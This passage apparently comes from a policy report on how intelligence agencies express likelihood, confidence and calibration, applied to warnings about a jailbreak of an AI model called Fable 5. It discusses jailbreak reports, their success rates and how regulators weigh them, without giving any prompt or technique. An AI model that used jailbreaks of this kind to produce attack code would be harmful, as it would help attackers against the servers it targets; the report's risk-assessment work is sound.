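Likelihood is the estimated chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence is how well supported that estimate is. Under ICD 203, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of source material, and on how well they understand the subject. Agencies usually express confidence as high, moderate or low.

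In ordinary speech, people often don't separate likelihood from confidence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is close to certain, or that the analysts have excellent evidence for a chance of 60%. ICD 203 therefore forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. The rule grew out of complaints from senior readers. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told writers of the President's Daily Brief to put the two in separate statements, and the 2015 directive extended this to every agency.

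In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with another way of keeping likelihood and confidence separate. It used percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material. A percentage and a letter would have been hard to confuse, but the agency dropped the experiment.

### Two judgments of 60%

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an analyst has to judge whether a new jailbreak would get a model to write working code for attacking a typical small company's email server.

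In the first case, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer have each tried the technique on 50 such servers. It worked in 90 of the 150 attempts, so the analyst puts the chance for the next server at 60%. The analyst might write: "The technique is likely (about 60%) to produce working attack code against a typical server. We have high confidence in this judgment because three laboratories tested the technique independently and got similar results."

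In the second case, an executive has told an official that a researcher at another firm can do this. Nobody in government has seen the prompt or the output. The analyst thinks the story has a two-in-three chance of being true. If it is true, the technique probably works nine times in ten, and if it is false, the technique doesn't work at all. Two thirds of 90% is again 60%. The first sentence of the report would be the same as in the first case, but the second would be "We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one second-hand account."

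The difference shows up when someone runs one more test. In the first case the estimate hardly moves: a success makes it 91 out of 151 and a failure 90 out of 151, both still about 60%. In the second case a success would confirm the story and raise the estimate to 90%. A failure would cut the chance that the story is true from two in three to one in six, and the estimate would fall to 15%. (In practice a failure would count for somewhat less, because a tester working from hearsay may have got the prompt wrong.)

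If a regulator had to make one final decision immediately, the two reports would deserve the same weight, because the chance of harm is 60% in both. But regulators can usually wait a few hours or take a reversible step, and then confidence matters a great deal.

For the well-tested flaw, the regulator would gain almost nothing by waiting for more tests of the same kind. It can accept the 60% estimate, consider how much damage the attack code could do and who is likely to use it, and then choose a measure.

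With the second-hand report, the regulator should use the first few hours to get the prompt from the researcher and have CAISI run it. Meanwhile, it can ask the developer for a measure that could be undone by morning, such as closer monitoring of accounts or a temporary block on the affected kind of request, and set a time to decide again. If a single night's misuse could be catastrophic, the regulator might have to restrict the model at once, even on this evidence. The restriction should then lapse or be reviewed when the test results arrive.

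Jassy's conversation with Bessent on June 11 looks closer to the second case. Amazon's researchers had a written report with prompts and outputs. If officials had read it before they called Anthropic the next day, the situation would have been somewhat closer to the first case, but the public accounts don't show whether they had.

### What agencies mean by "high confidence"

"High" and "low" confidence mean different things to different people, according to a paper that ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act. The paper comes from the National Intelligence University, the intelligence agencies' own college. The example assumes that everyone understands the terms the same way. The paper's information runs only to April 2019, so practice may have improved since.

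The university's researchers found that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about how to assign a judgment to one. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and kind of assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, and whether someone might be deceiving them. The 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels. The 2015 text lists things that confidence may rest on, but still doesn't define what makes it high, moderate or low. Agencies were still issuing their own new guidance as late as December 2018. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

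These differences could change the confidence label given to a model vulnerability. Suppose three laboratories have reproduced a jailbreak, and the open question is whether a foreign intelligence service will use it. One agency might report high confidence because the test data are excellent, while another might report low confidence because the tests provide no evidence about the service's intentions. Both would be following their own guidance. The regulator learns more from the reason for the label than from the label itself, and should ask for the reason whenever it is missing.

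The researchers also doubted that anyone can fully separate likelihood and confidence. They used the example of an invented country, Sylvania. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade its neighbor tomorrow. But they thought it was nonsense to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because analysts with such poor evidence shouldn't be nearly sure. Regulators can use this as a quick check. When a report describes a catastrophe as "almost certain" but with low confidence, somebody has probably confused how bad the outcome would be with how likely it is.

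The paper sets out four options for confidence levels (better guidance, a more rigorous construct, a replacement, or no change) but doesn't pick one. Until the agencies do, two agencies can send a regulator the same phrase and mean different things by it.

### Urgent warnings by phone and email

Some practitioners think the ICD 203 framework is too cumbersome. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments reported that only a tiny share used it. Analysts just wrote "likely" or "unlikely", and their best work was often an email or a phone call to the customer, which rarely suits a seven-point scale. The former analyst proposed four broader bands instead.

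This criticism is partly wrong. Analysts don't have to judge probabilities in steps of five percentage points, because only the two outermost bands are that narrow. "Likely" and "unlikely" each span 25 points.

Four bands would also lose information at the low probabilities, where a regulator most needs it. The proposed scale seems to use "unlikely" for everything below 30%. A 2% chance and a 25% chance that a jailbreak will lead to an attack on a water system would then get the same word, although the second is more than twelve times as large and might well justify a restriction that the first would not. The simpler scale could be worth the lost detail in everyday political forecasting, where most probabilities are nearer the middle and errors do less harm.

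The observation about calls and emails is harder to dismiss, because the June warning came that way. If analysts leave the scale out of calls and emails, regulators will lack it in the cases where they have the least time to ask what the analysts meant.

The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform* makes a related argument that the standards suit long written reports and could become a bureaucratic performance. Both pieces have a point about the length of the paperwork, but the core of ICD 203 can be said aloud in less than ten seconds: "Likely, about 60 percent. Low confidence, because it's one second-hand report and we haven't seen the prompt." Anthropic and the Commerce Department would have learned more from that than from "national security threat". The caller could also email the same words straight afterwards, so that the next person in the chain doesn't have to rely on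 someone's memory of the call.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4615, would turn the standards into law and require analysts to use the directive's probability terms. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends that the Senate pass it. Products of under 300 words would not need the new section explaining the tradecraft behind them, but they would still have to use the probability terms. That balance is about right for an urgent alert.

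The bill, however, covers only published products that draw on several types of intelligence. A phone call is not published, and a warning based solely on intercepted messages draws on one type, so the bill could miss both. ICD 203 does not require several types of intelligence, but it too is written for "analytic products", and it is unclear whether a phone call counts as one.

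## What readers understand by words such as "likely"

An American analyst who follows ICD 203 uses "likely" to mean a 55–80% chance. The official who reads the word may have a quite different number in mind, and usually neither will notice. Sherman Kent described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how he discovered this while serving on the board that drafted National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessments.

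### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 the board issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. It called an attack that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

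Kent then asked his colleagues on the board the same question. Each had meant a different probability, ranging from about 20% to 80%. This bothered Kent more than the State Department's misreading, because the board had gone over the text together and agreed on every word. It was their twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether they had really agreed on the others. Today, the NSA and CAISI could likewise both sign a statement that a jailbreak was "serious" and mean different things by it.

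Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a table of odds. They first assigned a number to each of eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On their second try, they started from the numbers and used only five levels.

| Kent's phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
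| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent left "possible" out of the table. He wanted analysts to use it only for important matters whose odds they could not estimate, and always without a modifier. A phrase such as "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility" lets a writer hint at odds without committing to any.

Some colleagues pasted the table on their office walls, others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on a compulsory vocabulary. He called his opponents "poets" because they thought a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general impression. He conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the analyst expresses it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside the essay, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement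 about other expressions.

The other standard example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, a failed landing by Cuban exiles that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had given a "fair" chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, 2018) quotes the writer Peter Wyden, who reported that a General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. Gray thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the project's key misunderstandings. The word can mean "reasonably good", so a reader who already wants to go ahead can take it as encouragement. Still, this is one man's recollection after 16 years, and it can't show that a percentage would have stopped the invasion.

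### Experiments with the climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also uses a fixed list of probability words, and psychologists have tested it more thoroughly than any intelligence agency's. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought was intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, a second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word.

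The panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. Volunteers who had no numbers in the text gave it a median reading of 33%, the same as for "unlikely". When the text gave a range beside the phrase, the median fell to 17%, which is still too high. The panel uses "very likely" for chances above 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers took it to mean less than 70%.

A much larger survey gave similar results. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarizes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numerical ranges beside the words brought readings closer to the intended meaning and made them more alike across languages, which would help a regulator who compares warnings from several allied governments.

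Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit the way people already use the words. Ho and three coauthors (2015) derived new cutoffs from Americans' answers and tested them on answers from Australians and Britons. About 40% of the Australian and British answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's own ranges, but most still fell outside.

### A key at the front or numbers beside the words

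Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test on the ICD 203 scale. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight sentences from American intelligence reports. Participants gave a minimum, maximum and best guess for each probability word. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%, so an answer of 1–15% shared 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges covered together, an overlap of 53%.

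| Where readers could find the numbers | Average overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

The table behind the link, which served the same purpose as a key at the front of a report, hardly helped. Only 47% of the people who had the link opened it, and those who did typically looked up two of the eight sentences. Few readers look up a word they think they know. Even the people who opened the table reached an overlap of only 44%, perhaps because they had gone back to their own meaning by the next sentence. Training may not solve this either. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn set numbers for set phrases, still varied when the context changed.

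People who saw the brackets may have copied the numbers, but copying is fine for a regulator because the aim is for the regulator to end up with the analyst's number. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalyzed the data with a fairer measure of agreement and reached the same conclusion. They also describe an experiment with 1,202 online participants and NATO's scale, in which agreement improved whether the range stood beside the word or replaced it, so analysts could apparently drop the words.

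A key can also get lost in an emergency, when people pass on single sentences. An aide may copy "a hostile group is likely to have the technique" into a message without the key. Kent's office met this problem when it had to produce some highly speculative tables about nuclear weapons. It printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the cautionary text.

### Analysts and expert readers

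Most of the people in these experiments had no connection with intelligence, so officials might do better. Agencies have had policies for communicating probability since the failure over Iraq (Dhami and Mandel, *Words or numbers*, 2020), so their staff have had years to get used to them. Yet *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that analysts express uncertainty in many different ways. Ho and colleagues asked a small group of Canadian analysts what the official American and British terms meant to them, and checked the answers against those of a group of British analysts. The analysts' meanings did not match the official ones. More encouragingly, Wintle and colleagues mention a study in which readers understood one Canadian unit's terms quite well.

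*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) compared experts with lay readers. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the nonexperts gave incoherent numerical translations of "likely" and "unlikely", so analysts can't rely on a reader's expertise to prevent misreadings. Both groups also confused probability with confidence. A reader may do this even when the two are stated in separate sentences, for instance by lowering a 60% probability to 40% because the analyst reported "low confidence".

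### Words that point towards or away from an event

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group heard that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of working and another heard that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group assigned the two phrases the same numbers, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when told it had "some possibility" of working. "Some possibility" draws attention to reasons the treatment might work, and "quite uncertain" to reasons it might not.

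The mismatch between the British and American scales has the same effect. The British phrase "realistic possibility" draws attention to the chance that an event will happen, while "unlikely", which Americans use for some of the same odds, draws attention to the chance that it won't. Kent had noticed this problem with describing a 30% chance. A 30% chance of something dangerous matters a great deal, but calling it "improbable" suggests that readers can ignore it.

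Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey a probability more clearly than a recommendation. The choice between "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" can therefore amount to advice on whether to restrict a model, even if the analyst sees it as a matter of style. This gives analysts who must stay out of policy a further reason to use numbers.

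Numbers don't completely remove the effect of wording, because a 25% chance of success sounds better than a 75% chance of failure. Kent addressed this by stating the probability both ways. He told readers in a note that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against an event, which left about one chance in four that it would happen.

### Words about severe outcomes

Readers also take the severity of an outcome as a clue to its probability. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites research in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when it referred to a severe outcome than to a more neutral one. An official might therefore read "unlikely" as, say, 20% in a sentence about a defaced website and 40% in a sentence about a hospital losing its patient records. Perhaps readers assume that an analyst wouldn't mention a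 disaster without some reason to expect it.

For a "very unlikely" catastrophe, this would add to the tendency to read extreme words as closer to 50%. Both errors raise the reader's estimate and could lead to a needless shutdown. The tendency towards 50% is not universal, however. Participants in Wintle and colleagues' experiment read "unlikely" as 29% on average, well inside the official range of 20–45%. The safest course is to state the probability as a number and describe the harm in a separate sentence.

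### The objection that numbers give false precision

Intelligence officers have argued for decades about whether to express likelihood in percentages. In the 1970s Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't use them as weather forecasters do, according to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can*. In 2015 the agency stated in its guidance that it did not condone percentages for likelihood in its products. Opponents make the serious objection that a weather forecaster can draw on thousands of similar days, while an analyst with one second-hand report about a jailbreak has nothing comparable. If the analyst writes "60%", an official may think somebody measured it and act too boldly.

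*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether this happens. It gave 208 national security officials, three quarters of them military officers, invented scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some officials read the chances in words and others in percentages. In one version of the rescue, for instance, some read that it was "likely" that the hostages were in the suspected compound, and others read that it was 65% likely. The officials used seven-point scales to rate their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information. Another 199 officials read only the rescue scenario, and 1,458 people recruited online took the full survey.

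Numbers did not make any group more willing to act. Among the 208 officials, average support was about the same with either format. Among the other 199, support was lower with percentages than with words (4.52 versus 5.33), and willingness to wait was higher (4.11 versus 3.14). The online group was also less supportive when it saw numbers.

These results are fairly good evidence against the charge of recklessness. But both versions of the rescue scenario included a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would respond to a percentage without one. Caution also isn't always right, because restricting a model is itself an action, and an official who becomes warier of acting might leave a dangerous model running.

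In a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people who estimated in percentages were more overconfident than people who chose from seven phrases. This was mainly a problem among the weakest estimators, and the better half did about equally well with either format. The overconfidence may also be easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

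The objectors also have some evidence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) reports an experiment in which about 2,300 people read statistics with a numerical statement of uncertainty, a verbal one or none. For statistics about the present, the verbal statement made the figures seem more uncertain (an average rating of 4.54), but the numerical one made no difference (3.70, compared with 3.72 for no statement). An official may likewise read "50–70%" without noticing how uncertain the estimate is. The number should therefore come with a plain sentence about the evidence, such as "we haven't seen the prompt".

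Budescu and colleagues also recommend matching the width of a range to the evidence. An analyst could justify a range of 55–65% for a jailbreak that three laboratories have tested 150 times. For the second-hand story in the previous section, the analyst could write "about 60%, but one test could move this to 15% or 90%", which makes clear that the 60% is not a measurement.

Numbers also expose disagreement. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". Kent's board had differed by three times as much without realizing it, but the president knew that his advisers differed and by how much, even though their numbers may not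 have been accurate.

### What "can be bypassed" leaves out

A percentage helps only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, emphasizes that decision makers need the bottom-line meaning of an analysis in its context, which they often cannot work out for themselves. "The model's safeguards can be bypassed" does not give them that meaning, because it could describe either an emergency or a routine problem.

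Part of the trouble is that "could" and "can" each have two meanings. Kent pointed out that analysts used "could" both for something that might happen and for something a country was able to do, whether or not it was doing it. He also observed that any of ten horses in a race can possibly win, even one with three legs. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks of Fable 5, so in this weak sense everyone already knew that the safeguards could be bypassed.

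A phrase such as "likely to work" doesn't indicate how often a technique succeeds. Suppose it succeeds in only 3 of 40 attempts. Someone who can try 20 times has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the developer closes the account after the second try, the chance is about 14%. An analyst should therefore report the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts an attacker is likely to get.

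The reader also has to guess who can carry out the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers are professionals, and their success doesn't show whether a teenager with written instructions could repeat it. The phrase also doesn't indicate the effort required, which might be ten minutes of typing or a month of work by a team. Officials hinted at the finder's skill when they announced in June that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, but they told the public nothing about the success rate or the effort.

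Vagueness about the event also distorts how people read the probability word. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, volunteers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 meters. The difference may have had other causes, but the researchers advise authors to define the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it.

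An analyst who followed that advice might write the following (the figures are invented): "Testers without hacking experience, following written instructions, got working attack code in 3 of 40 attempts, each lasting about ten minutes. We think it likely (about 70%) that at least one criminal group will obtain such code this way within a week if the developer changes nothing." An analyst who doesn't know how many attempts failed should say so in the report, so that the regulator can ask the finder before deciding.

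## Calibration: checking stated probabilities against outcomes

An official who reads "likely (about 70%)" knows what the analyst believes, but still has to decide how far to trust the number. The official can do this by checking the outcomes of a hundred such claims. One is not enough, because the analyst expects three in ten to be wrong. If about 70 of the hundred prove true, the analyst is well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. If only 50 prove true, the analyst is overconfident, and if 90 do, underconfident.

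Calibration is only one part of accuracy. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false.

Calibration also differs from caution. Lowering every 90% estimate to 70% improves an analyst's calibration if those claims come true 70% of the time, but worsens it if they come true 90% of the time.

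### The Brier score

The most common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

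Suppose an agency makes ten claims about jailbreaks, gives each a 90% chance of being true, and seven prove true. Each true claim adds 0.01 (0.1 squared) to the total, and each false one adds 0.81 (0.9 squared). The total is 2.5, so the average is 0.25. The agency would have scored the same by saying 50% every time, even though most of its claims were true, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight.

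The table shows how four analysts would score on the same ten claims.

| What the analyst said | Brier score | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.25 | Overconfident | None |
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 | Too cautious | None |
| 70% for all ten | 0.21 | Perfect | None |
| 60% for the seven true claims, 40% for the three false ones | 0.16 | Far too cautious | Perfect |

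*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) uses a standard formula in which the score equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error. Uncertainty is the score someone would get by stating the overall rate every time, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The first analyst has no discrimination and a calibration error of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, so the score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. The last analyst's discrimination is 0.21, which cancels the uncertainty, so the score is just the calibration error of 0.16.

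The last analyst is also the most useful to a regulator. Once the regulator notices the pattern, it can read this analyst's "60%" as nearly certain. A similar adjustment wouldn't help with the other three, because they gave no hint of which claims were false.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts put a number out of ten beside each forecast. One analyst judged it very unlikely (1/10) that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the division later recorded what had happened.

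The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, against 0.24 for someone who stated the overall rate every time. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their probabilities missed the true frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mainly because they were underconfident, especially on hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Making the numbers more extreme, for example by turning 75% into 90%, cut the error to under 5 points. But the researchers had fitted this correction to the same forecasts, and they warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records.

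Many forecasts went unscored because the analysts had given no number to about 16% of them, finding words like "could" and "might" too vague to translate into probabilities, and because the outcome was ambiguous for about a fifth of the rest. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts and again found underconfidence, but they could not code 1,609 of them.

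Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspected that the questions were easy. The analysts had near-perfect scores on more than half of them, and experts had rated the difficulty only in retrospect, when hindsight makes most things look predictable. The 2017 paper partly answers this objection, since the reports' most prominent judgments did as well as the rest. The unit is still hard to compare with any other group, because no other group answered the same questions.

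### Accuracy lost by rounding

An agency can also lose accuracy when it turns a number into a word. Friedman and four coauthors measured this loss in a 2018 study of 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 1,832 participants gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. Under ICD 203, for example, 60% and 78% are both "likely", so both become 67.5%.

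| Categories | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, best 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven (the ICD 203 terms) | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three (such as low, moderate and high confidence) | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two (such as "we assess", which implies only "likely") | 31.4% | 562% |

The best forecasters' losses are so large partly because their original scores were so small. On the median question, their losses were 1.7%, 55% and 142%.

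Ordinary forecasters' estimates lose very little accuracy when expressed in the seven official terms, if the reader takes each term to mean its midpoint. The experiments on probability words showed that readers mostly don't do this. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that the Canadian forecasts lost substantial accuracy when readers interpreted the words for themselves. The case for numbers therefore depends more on how readers interpret the words than on how wide the categories are. Using "high confidence" in place of a probability loses considerable accuracy even with an ideal reader.

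Estimating probabilities more finely doesn't seem to require unusual people. In the tournament, an hour of training and working in teams each made forecasters' fine distinctions more informative. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for overall accuracy.

### Officials' overconfidence

Friedman found much worse calibration in a 2025 survey of military officers and civilian officials studying at four military colleges in NATO countries. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

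Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two thirds of them would have done better by answering 50% throughout, which scores 0.25. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their scores. The two-minute briefing on overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than 0.25.

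The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they saw. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%.

An official who hears only "someone has bypassed the safeguards" may have the same tendency. It would help to ask the analyst for separate probabilities that the report describes a dangerous bypass, a routine defensive answer or a mistake by the finder, and to check that the three probabilities add up to 100%.

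### Why the two groups differ

The Canadian analysts had time, specialist knowledge and managers who reviewed their drafts. They also knew they would have to defend a bad forecast in person. The officials gave quick answers to questions that somebody else had chosen, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers. Tetlock and Mellers add that 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered periods of less than a year. Accountability and short time frames favor good calibration, and fear of blame can make careful analysts underconfident.

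These explanations are plausible, but an experiment by Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, suggests that the form of the question also matters. They asked 70 Canadian analysts two kinds of question about city populations. The analysts were overconfident when giving a range that would contain the true figure 90% of the time, but underconfident when judging whether one city was larger than another and how sure they were. Nobody held them accountable for either answer, so fear of blame can't be the whole explanation.

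The analysts then took a commercial calibration course lasting three to four hours. It made them less confident on both tasks, apparently because it taught caution. This helped with the ranges but made them even more underconfident on the comparisons. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* raises the same worry about the agencies' general warnings against overconfidence, which could simply make reports vaguer.

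A regulator should therefore be wary of discounting all stated probabilities by a standard amount. Friedman advises officials to treat things they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. That would have improved most answers in the survey but made the Canadian forecasts worse. An estimate given in an urgent phone call about a jailbreak is probably more like the survey answers, since the caller has had little time and no reviewer. For a written assessment, the regulator needs the agency's own record of forecasts and outcomes.

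Few agencies could supply a record of how their stated probabilities compared with outcomes. Mandel and Irwin report that most intelligence organizations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know in which direction their forecasts tend to err.

### Warnings that prevent their own test

Forecasts about AI vulnerabilities are harder to check because the developer may fix the flaw before the forecast period ends. Suppose an agency says there is a 70% chance that a criminal group will get attack code from a model within a week if the developer changes nothing. The developer fixes the flaw on the second day, and no attack follows. The forecast applied only if the developer changed nothing, so the outcome can't settle a dispute between critics who call the warning a false alarm and an agency that says it prevented an attack.

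The June order had this effect, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with the original version of Fable 5 during the weeks it was offline. Even if the model had stayed online, a month without reported attacks would have proved little, because victims may not notice an attack or know which tools the attacker used.

Forecasts that begin with "if" are common in intelligence work. They made up 15% of the judgments in the first Canadian study, and Mandel and Barnes did not score them.

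When regulators act on forecasts, they also bias the record of the forecasts that can still be checked. If a regulator restricts a model whenever the agency puts the chance of an attack above 50%, only the lower forecasts can be compared with what happens without intervention. The agency could build an excellent record at 10% and 20% without anyone learning whether its 80% forecasts are accurate.

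### Turning a warning into scoreable claims

The agency can avoid much of this problem by adding claims whose outcomes a fix won't affect. A warning such as "this jailbreak poses a serious cyber risk" can't be scored, because no event would prove it wrong. The agency could instead ask what would have to be true for the warning to be justified, and give each answer a probability and a date. The probabilities here are invented.

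| Claim | Stated chance | What it helps the regulator judge |
|---|---|---|
| An independent laboratory will reproduce this on at least 5 of 10 listed tasks within seven days | 80% | Whether the technique works beyond the finder's own examples |
| With the same instructions, a named public model from another developer will complete at least 5 of the same tasks within seven days | 40% | Whether attackers gain anything new |
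| The developer's records will show within seven days that someone other than the finder had already used the technique | 15% | Whether anyone else has it |
| The developer's first fix will block at least 95 of the laboratory's first 100 attempts | 70% | Whether a repair could replace a restriction |

Before testing starts, the agency should list the tasks in its claim, so that nobody can pick the easy ones afterwards. The claim should also specify the model version, the number of attempts per task and what counts as success, such as code that runs and opens the test server. If the laboratory never gets access, the claim is void. The agency should publish its void claims, or at least count them, because otherwise it could hide likely failures among them.

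The developer also has to keep a copy of the model with its old safeguards, so the laboratory can still run the test after the fix. This seems practical, since Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5.

A good record on laboratory claims doesn't guarantee good judgment about a hostile group's plans. In Kelly and Mandel's experiment, analysts did two tasks about city populations, and those who improved most on one were no more likely than the rest to improve on the other. An agency should keep separate records for technical claims and for claims about people's intentions.

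The score penalizes an exaggerated warning and a missed one equally, although Tetlock and Mellers note that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III shouldn't expect public praise. An agency could also improve its average score by adding claims that are almost sure to come true. The regulator can limit this by choosing some of the claims itself.

### The objection that there are too few cases

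An agency may receive only a few serious jailbreak reports a year, and such a small record can be badly misleading. If the claims an agency makes with 80% confidence are true only 60% of the time, a set of ten independent claims would still include at least eight correct ones about one time in six, making the agency look perfectly calibrated or even too cautious. With 100 independent claims, it would almost never get 80 or more right.

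Splitting each warning into four or five claims provides more data, but not four or five times as much, because if the original report was a hoax, most of the claims about it will be wrong. Friedman and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem, so they based their statistics on the 380 questions instead of treating 888,328 forecasts as independent.

The agency could add cases by scoring its claims about ordinary software flaws, which are far more common, or by testing its analysts on old jailbreak reports whose results they haven't seen. The 15 Canadian analysts produced over 1,500 scoreable forecasts in less than seven years of normal work. Running a survey like Friedman's, processing the answers and giving each participant feedback took about 20 minutes per group.

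Even ten claims can expose gross overconfidence. If an agency gives each of ten independent claims a 99% chance of being true and two prove false, the agency was either very unlucky or overconfident. A well-calibrated agency would get two or more wrong in fewer than one in 200 such sets.

The objection is strongest for rare disasters. Suppose an agency gives 50 different jailbreaks a 2% chance each of leading to a catastrophe, and the true chance is 6%. About one time in five, no more than one catastrophe would follow, and the agency's record would look consistent with its 2% estimate. No regulator could wait for 50 such cases either. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) found that many people in the intelligence agencies resist scoring and would rather have critics review the reasoning. For a 2% chance of catastrophe, such a review is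 probably the best check, though the reviewers can still ask for a score on the more testable claims that the 2% depends on.

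## Severity: how much harm a vulnerability makes possible

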